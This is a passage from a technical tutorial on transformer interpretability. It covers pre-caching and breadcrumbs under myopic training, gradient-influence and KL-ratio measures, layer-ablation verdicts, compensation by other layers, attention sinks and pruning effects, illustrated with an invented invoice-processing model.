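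Part of that gain comes from the extra computation. A control version also has the extra tokens, but uses them for both jobs by keeping their keys and values for the long term instead. It gained 0.021 nats in the smallest model and 0.048 in the largest. Separating the two jobs accounts for the rest of the gain, which is about 0.02 nats in all five model sizes. The total gain grows with model size because of the part that the control shares, so the growth isn't evidence that the two jobs compete more in larger models. The 0.02 nats matches the result for GPT-2, but the experiments are too different for the match to be strong evidence.

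A small cost doesn't mean that the model prepares little, because the residual stream has room for both kinds of information.

### Features that no current prediction needs

Rofin and colleagues asked which features depend on pre-caching. They began with two artificial tasks for two-layer models. In both, the first ten tokens are random choices from a vocabulary of three, so nothing the model computes at those positions can help it predict the next token.

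In *Majority*, the next ten tokens are drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first ten. In *Conditioned Majority*, they are drawn from the tokens that most often came right after the token "A". The second task takes two steps, much like those of an induction head. The first layer has to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", and the second layer attends to the positions where it was.

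The researchers removed pre-caching with myopic training. To remove circuit sharing, they used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The second set could still attend to the keys and values that the first produced. The table gives the accuracy on the first token after the random part, where a random guess is right at least a third of the time.

| Task | Normal | Separate weights | Myopic | Myopic with separate weights |
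|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Myopic training did almost no harm on Majority, because the model needs the most frequent token for the current prediction from the tenth position on, and the shared weights then compute it at earlier positions too. On Conditioned Majority, knowing whether the preceding token was "A" doesn't help the current prediction at any position. Myopic training therefore doesn't reward recording it anywhere, so the shared weights have no such computation to repeat at other positions.

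Results from probes on the first layer's output fit this account. During the random part of both tasks, the models represented the relevant feature least reliably when they had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing. Restoring either one made the representation more reliable.

Next, Rofin and colleagues tried to measure how much each part of the gradient contributes to a given feature. They train a model, fit a probe with direction $w$, and then repeat the training from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. At each step, they compare the feature's current value with its value in the finished model, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

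$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( w \cdot h_i^l(\theta) - w \cdot h_i^l(\theta^*) \big)^2$$

The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the inner product $\nabla_\theta R \cdot G$. It is positive if a training step based on that part moves the feature closer to its final value. Summing the influence over all steps gives each part's total contribution.

They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. The model sees only the list of moves and must predict a legal next move. Probes can recover the board from its vectors, including squares that don't affect which moves are currently legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total influence.

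| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two influences are positive. Circuit sharing seems to contribute the most, which makes sense because a square that doesn't matter now often matters a few moves later. Probes also recovered these squares less accurately than the others, and the difference grew in higher layers.

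The small pre-cached influence may understate how much pre-caching matters. When Rofin and colleagues trained the Othello model myopically, it performed worse and represented the board much less well. One possible reason is that the shared part at one position includes pre-caching signal from all the other positions, and myopic training removes that signal too. The influence figures also come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

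### Why two language studies found such different gaps

Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopia gap in these models was 0.76 nats, about six times the gap in GPT-2.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and vector width | 12 layers, 768 | 4 layers, 128 |
| Training text | 4.6 million web passages, seen once | 256,000 story excerpts, about four passes |
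| Length of each text | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Where the gradient stops | Before the key and value weights | After the key and value weights |
| Loss with normal training | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Loss with myopic training | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Text length can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both. Model size alone probably doesn't explain it either, since the gap grew with size in Pythia, but here the smaller model has the larger gap.

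Where the gradient stops may matter most. In the GPT-2 experiment, training treated the earlier token's residual stream as fixed but still adjusted the key and value weights that later tokens use to read it, so the model could learn to extract breadcrumbs. According to the description of the TinyStories experiment, training treated the earlier tokens' keys and values as fixed. The key and value weights then learn only from each token's attention to itself, and are not trained to make information available to other tokens.

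Even if the record of the preceding word is present as a breadcrumb, an induction head must still learn key weights that pick it out. Only the first version of myopic training allows this. Some of the 0.76 nats may therefore reflect a loss of the ability to read earlier tokens, as well as a loss of preparation. This objection applies less to Conditioned Majority, because its record doesn't help any current prediction under either version.

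The stories and the short training may also have contributed. The TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps, and the myopic ones might have caught up somewhat with more training, although their loss was much higher from early on. Neither study trained the same model with both versions of the cut, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the version matters.

In the TinyStories experiments, probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on normal and myopic models, and the direct influence on these features was clearly larger than the pre-cached influence. So if later tokens use an earlier word's grammatical role, they are probably using a breadcrumb, a by-product of predicting the next token. The exception was a token's place in the original story. The models saw only a random excerpt, so they had to infer from its content whether it came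 from near the beginning or the end. In the second and third of the four layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than the current prediction did.

### A ratio for finished models

Repeating the training of a large model to learn where its features came from is rarely affordable. Rofin and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs only the finished model. Remove a feature with direction $w$ from the residual stream at position $i$, keep the text fixed, and compare the predictions before and after:

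$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i} D_{\text{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, \tilde p_j)}{D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \tilde p_i)}$$

$Q(w)$ is the total later-token effect divided by the own-token effect. A high value means that the feature mainly serves later predictions, and a low value means that it mainly serves the current one. $Q(w)$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence if removing the feature is a small change and the model's predictions match the true probabilities, which makes the KL divergence equal to the increase in expected loss. Neither condition holds exactly in practice.

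They used it on Gemma 2 2B, with features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's vector from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable property of the text. For each feature, they took texts in which it was especially active, set the feature to zero at the token where it was most active, and measured the effect at that token and the next ten. They dropped features that had little effect anywhere, which left 14,565 of the 16,384.

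The values ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. Features related to code or the structure of text were more common at both extremes. Features for script and stylesheet references in web pages and for the article "An" were among the lowest. The feature for class and method definitions had the highest value, and one for colons and other punctuation was also in the top ten. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation was 1.63 for code-like and structural features (a factor of about 5) and 1.23 for the others (a factor of about 3.4).

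Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text such as code requires more pre-caching because the model has to keep track of a structure over many tokens. The extreme values of $Q(w)$ may have a simpler explanation. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain in context, and removing a feature barely changes an almost certain prediction. If such a token comes right after the feature, the denominator is tiny and $Q(w)$ becomes very large. If several come later, the numerator is tiny instead. For example, a feature with a total later effect of 0.05 nats and a $Q(w)$ of 13,700 would have an own-token effect of only about 0.000004 nats. Halving that own-token effect would double $Q(w)$, even though the difference is too small to matter.

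It is therefore safer to look at the effects on the current prediction and on later ones separately before dividing them. The ratio $Q(w)$ also grows with the number of later tokens in the sum. A feature that affects the current prediction and each of ten later ones equally has a $Q(w)$ of 10, so a value above 1 doesn't by itself mean that later tokens depend on the feature more than the current one does. When a sparse autoencoder is used to remove a feature, the runs with and without the feature should both use the rebuilt vector, since otherwise the autoencoder's errors add to both effects.

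### Predicting later tokens is a different matter

Rofin and colleagues found that features with a high $Q(w)$, which mainly serve later predictions, tended to be less useful for predicting later tokens than features that mainly serve the current prediction. They trained linear maps, similar to those in Future Lens, to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from Gemma's layer-15 vectors. They then measured how close each feature's direction was to the directions the maps relied on most. This closeness correlated negatively with $Q(w)$ however far ahead the maps predicted.

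They take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why later tokens can be decoded in advance. This seems plausible, because the same topic or phrase often makes both the next word and the following ones more likely. But the result is less informative about how much pre-caching there is, because a feature can be essential to later tokens without predicting any of them. In Conditioned Majority, the record that the preceding token was "A" doesn't favour any particular later token. It only determines where the second layer attends. So if a linear map finds nothing new after a layer, that is weak evidence that the layer does nothing for later tokens.

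$Q(w)$ describes the region around the finished model, not its training history. A feature may have first developed because it improved the current prediction, and later tokens may have learned to read it only afterwards. If another layer then took over the original job, the feature would have a high $Q(w)$ even though the direct part of the gradient had created it. The ratio also has no term for circuit sharing, which has no separately measurable effect when a feature is removed. To tell these histories apart, one has to repeat the training and measure the three parts of the gradient along the way.

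## Reaching a verdict on one layer

Most tests of a layer need information that an easier test can supply, such as which position to patch or which later token to measure. It therefore saves work to start with the lens reading, then measure the layer's effects, and only then look for what reads its output and what that output contains.

### An order of work

Suppose an engineer has a 32-layer model that processes invoices. Near the top of each invoice is the sentence "All amounts are in euros." At its full stop, the logit lens reading hardly changes across layer 14. (The model and all its numbers are invented.) The engineer takes 200 invoices with at least 500 tokens after that full stop, keeps the text fixed, and does the following:

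1. Measure the lens change. The readings before and after layer 14 differ by 0.01 nats on average, so the layer is lens-idle there.
2. Measure the own-token effect. Skipping the layer at the full stop changes the prediction there by 0.05 nats. Since that is more than the lens change, higher layers at the full stop probably use the output.
3. Measure the later-token effect. In the same run, the next 500 predictions change by 0.002 nats on average, or 1 nat in total.
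4. Find the reader. About 80% of that total comes from ten tokens, each at the end of an amount, where the model has to predict a currency. These predictions change by 0.08 nats each. Removing layer 14's output from only the values that layers 18 to 20 compute at the full stop changes them by 0.07 nats, so attention in those layers does most of the reading.
5. Identify the content. The engineer makes a copy of each invoice in pounds. A probe can distinguish the two currencies 61% of the time from the vector that enters layer 14, and 97% of the time from the vector that leaves it. Swapping in the layer's output from the pounds version raises the probability of "pounds" after an amount from 2% to 30%.

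Steps 2 and 3 can share a run because skipping the layer at one token affects only that token and later ones. Someone without a position in mind would start with the four-run design, which skips the layer at all earlier tokens, and then narrow down the set of tokens.

The two measured effects lead to a verdict on a lens-idle layer:

| Own-token effect | Later-token effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
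| Negligible | Negligible, even with likely backups removed | Unused on this kind of text |
| Clear | Negligible | Used later at the same position |
| Negligible | Clear | Used by later tokens |
| Clear | Clear | Used by both |
| Either one is uncertain, or changes with the way of removing the layer | | Undecided |

The engineer should set the thresholds for a negligible effect before seeing the results, for example 0.01 nats for the own-token effect and 0.1 nats for the later total. An effect is clear if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above its threshold, and negligible if the whole interval lies below it. The lack of a statistically significant effect doesn't show that a layer is unused, because a small test can easily miss a real effect. Layer 14 is used for both the own-token prediction and later predictions.

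### Totals, averages and baselines

Which of the two uses looks more important depends on the score:

| Score | Layer 14 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own-token effect | 0.05 nats | How much does the prediction at the full stop depend on the output? |
| Average later effect | 0.002 nats | How much does a typical later prediction depend on it? |
| Total later effect | 1 nat | How much does the rest of the text depend on it as a whole? |
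| Largest later effect | 0.08 nats | Does any later prediction depend on it? |

The own-token effect is 25 times the average later effect, but the total later effect is 20 times the own-token effect. The average and total would be the same if the effect were exactly 0.002 nats at each of the 500 later tokens, so you need the maximum or a plot of the individual tokens to tell whether the effect is spread out or concentrated at a few of them.

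The total has an exact meaning when the normal model wrote the later text itself. Let $P$ and $\tilde P$ be the probabilities that the normal and the altered model give to whole continuations. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \tilde P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t' > t} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{t'} \,\|\, \tilde p_{t'})\Big]$$

A total of 1 nat means that the normal model gives its own continuations, on average (geometric mean), about 2.7 times the probability that the altered model gives them. If the full stop is in a prompt, the total is the only one of the two effects that can matter to the user, because the model discards its prediction at the full stop.

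The total depends on how far ahead one measures. Suppose the first amount comes 30 tokens after the full stop, and each prediction before it changes by only 0.0004 nats. This layer's ratio $Q(w)$ would then be 20 when measured over 500 tokens, but only 0.08 when measured over the next ten.

Noise also adds up in the total, because KL divergence is never negative and small numerical differences between two runs don't cancel. To measure this noise, the engineer should run the unaltered model twice with different batch sizes and total the KL divergence between the runs in the same way. If that gives 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.05 nats over 500 tokens, a total of 1 nat from the altered model is well above the noise.

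For comparison with real models, Ma and colleagues found that storing the recurrent states of their hybrid models in compressed form changed predictions by 0.002–0.007 nats per token. Predictions changed 1.9–3.5 times as much in NVIDIA's official four-bit versions of three of the models, which store many weights less precisely to save memory. An average change of 0.002 nats is therefore smaller than many users already accept to save memory. It could still do harm in the invoices, because most of it falls on the currency.

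Effects from different earlier tokens can't simply be added together. For small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits, He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, derive the approximation

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{v \sim p}(\Delta z_v)$$

Doubling a small change in the logits roughly quadruples the divergence. Suppose that skipping a layer at any one of ten earlier tokens changes a later prediction by 0.002 nats. Skipping it at all ten would change the prediction by about 0.02 nats if the ten logit changes are unrelated, 0.2 nats if they are all in the same direction, and possibly nothing if they cancel. Only a run that skips the layer at all ten tokens at once can show which case holds.

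The number of texts needed depends on the verdict, with each invoice counting as one sample. If the total effect has a standard deviation of 2 nats across invoices, 200 invoices give a standard error of 0.14 nats, which is precise enough to detect an effect of 1 nat. Ten invoices would give a standard error of 0.63 nats, which is too large to distinguish that effect from zero. Calling a layer unused also requires enough texts to catch rare uses. A use that occurs in a share $f$ of texts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about $3/f$ texts, so ruling out a use that occurs in 1% of texts takes about 300 texts.

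### When other layers make up for the loss

Skipping a layer can also have a small effect because the rest of the model compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced a layer's attention output at the last token with its output from another prompt, and compared the fall in the top token's logit with the original output's direct contribution to that logit. For most prompts and layers the fall was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement can also disrupt higher layers.

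A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at individual neurons in the last feed-forward block. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that responded most accounted for only about half of the total change, so compensation can be spread too widely to find by checking a few likely components.

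In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just below it in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When they removed the lower layer's output, the next layer's output instead pointed partly in the same direction as the missing output, which may partly make up for the loss. In Llama 3.1 8B, this opposition was more frequent at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words. A line break averaged 12.4 opposed pairs of layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Skipping one layer may therefore be least informative at some of the tokens where models store information for later.

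Researchers disagree about what compensation is. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat it as a backup that switches on when a component is removed. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28 from its normal 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backup is active all along, normally opposing the component, and that this opposition fades when the component is removed.

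Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and weakened one or two key neurons step by step. A component that switches on should stay the same until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Of 81 higher-layer components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test. But these results cover only two tasks, each measured at a single answer token.

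The difference affects how to interpret a skip. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a counterweight normally subtracts 0.7, the layer's net contribution in the normal model is 0.3. If a dormant backup supplies the missing 0.7 when the layer is removed, the layer normally contributes the full 1, and the skip underestimates its contribution. Either way, 0.3 is the right answer for someone who only wants to know whether removing this one layer is safe. But removing several layers may remove the backup too.

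To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing a candidate in the normal model and again with the main components already removed, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the normal model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out these backups. With the main heads removed, holding the top-ranked candidates at their normal outputs made the model do much worse, which confirms that changes in those candidates had been preserving the answer.

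The engineer can test layer 14 the same way, by skipping it at the full stop while holding the outputs of all higher layers there at their normal values. If this hurts later predictions more than the ordinary skip, the higher layers had been compensating. Later tokens can also get the currency from the word "euros", so the next run should skip layer 14 at both tokens. Another sign of compensation is a joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, skipping layer 14 might lower the logit difference between "euros" and "pounds" by 0.4 and skipping layer 15 by 0.3, while skipping both lowers it by 1.6.

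### States the model doesn't normally reach

A large effect can be misleading too, because removing an output may leave the higher layers with an input unlike any they have processed before. Ahmad and colleagues give a way to measure this for a single neuron. Take two prompts that differ only in whether the statement is true. If the neuron's value is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on the other, they place any replacement value $v$ at

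$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The normal value is at 1, the other prompt's value is at −1, and the midpoint, which favors neither answer, is at 0. If a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero on the true statement puts it at −4, far beyond the false statement's −1. Zeroing the neuron is then more like pushing it strongly towards "false" than deleting its information.

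The neuron's average is usually closer to neutral, but it can still be far off for a pair with similar values, because the denominator is then small. A value from a random text may be close to neutral or far from it. McGrath and colleagues used substitutes from 15 other prompts because results varied so much from one substitute to the next.

The clearest warning sign is disagreement between methods. If skipping layer 14 has a large effect, but replacing its output with the average or with outputs from several other invoices has little, the engineer should not reach a verdict until they know why. Skipping the layer removes the constant part of its output, while the replacements keep it, and this may explain the difference. The random-vector control can show whether the higher layers are fragile in general.

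Weakening the output gradually is another check. If the model responds smoothly, removing half the output should have about a quarter of the effect of removing all of it, because KL divergence grows with the square of small changes. For layer 14, that would be about 0.25 nats in total. An effect that appears only near full removal is suspicious but doesn't prove a fault, since attention can switch from one token to another at some point.

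### The first token

The first token needs its own run because of the attention sink. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the sink to a huge vector that arises at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text, and the sink appears in the layers just above layer 7.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that many attention heads can depend on a single output. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 85–100% of the heads in a typical layer gave the start-of-text marker at least 30% of their attention on average. No head did so after they removed the first feed-forward block's output at that token. The layer where the huge vector appears is fixed for each model, though some models, including Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, build it up over more than one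 layer.

A layer like this would correctly get the verdict "used by later tokens". A jump in the size of the first token's vector at that layer and a similar effect in every text suggest that the sink is responsible. If it is, leaving the layer in place at the first token should remove most of the effect. Replacing the layer's output there with its average over many texts should also preserve most of the sink, because the vector hardly varies across texts.

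Other tokens can act as sinks, so the same check is worth running at any token that receives unusually heavy attention. Cancedda found that tokens receiving more attention tend to have more of their vector in the directions that the unembedding reads weakly. A lens is also most likely to miss a write at these tokens.

A change in predictions can also be an improvement. When Shi and colleagues slightly weakened the sink in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the entries that feed into attention, the model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. KL divergence counts helpful and harmful changes alike, whereas the loss on the actual next tokens, or a task score, shows whether the model got better or worse.

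### One predicted token or a whole reply

How a task is scored can also reverse the verdict on a layer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, the middle and deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B looked dispensable when the models scored given answers to MMLU questions, but necessary when they wrote their own answers to the same questions.

One reason is that choosing among given answers depends only on how the model ranks them. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this by having Qwen3-8B both choose and write answers to the same questions, before and after removing half of its individual weights, rather than whole layers. On questions in several languages that the full model had answered correctly both ways, the pruned model often still chose the right answer but no longer wrote it. In those cases, the right answer's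 first token had a median rank of 3.5, so typically only two or three other tokens ranked above it.

Errors also build up over a reply. When He, Sun and colleagues removed eight attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its MMLU score barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.0%, but its score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 48.4% to 36.2%. They describe how an early error affects later tokens by changing the keys and values in the cache, and how it can also change which token the model writes, so that later tokens follow a different text. A test that ends at the first token of the reply misses both effects. If removing a layer adds just a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, the first token will look fine, but only 37% of 500-token replies will avoid such a mistake ($0.998^{500} \approx 0.37$).

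Build-up isn't the whole explanation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially. A one-token test can therefore detect the damage if predicting that token requires the removed layer's computation.

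A failed reply also doesn't show that later tokens read the layer's output. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that Qwen3-8B's performance on GSM8K depended heavily on several individual layers, including layer 35. At most one layer comes after layer 35, so most of the damage from removing it probably comes from worse predictions at the reply tokens themselves.

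To separate these causes, one can skip the layer only in the prompt, leaving it in place at the last prompt token, and then score the same questions in three ways:

- Compare the probabilities of the given answers.
- Feed in the normal model's reply and measure the change at each token. A change that grows along the reply suggests that errors are building up through the cache.
- Let the model write its own reply. If it fails here although the changes in the fixed reply are small, a few different word choices probably led it astray.

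Free-form replies also need a baseline, because a model that samples its tokens at random gives different answers from one run to the next. Ma and colleagues compared their altered models with a second sample from the original model, and the answers changed about as often in both. Exact details need separate test questions, because the earlier failures to copy identifiers hardly affected the average loss.

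To test layer 14, the engineer could ask the model to summarize each invoice. Suppose the model ranks "euros" above "pounds" in all 200 cases, with or without the layer's output at the full stop. When generating its own summaries, the normal model uses the right currency throughout in 196 cases, but the model without that output does so in only 171. A second sample from the normal model gives 195, so random variation can't explain the drop, and the engineer should keep the layer's output at that full stop.
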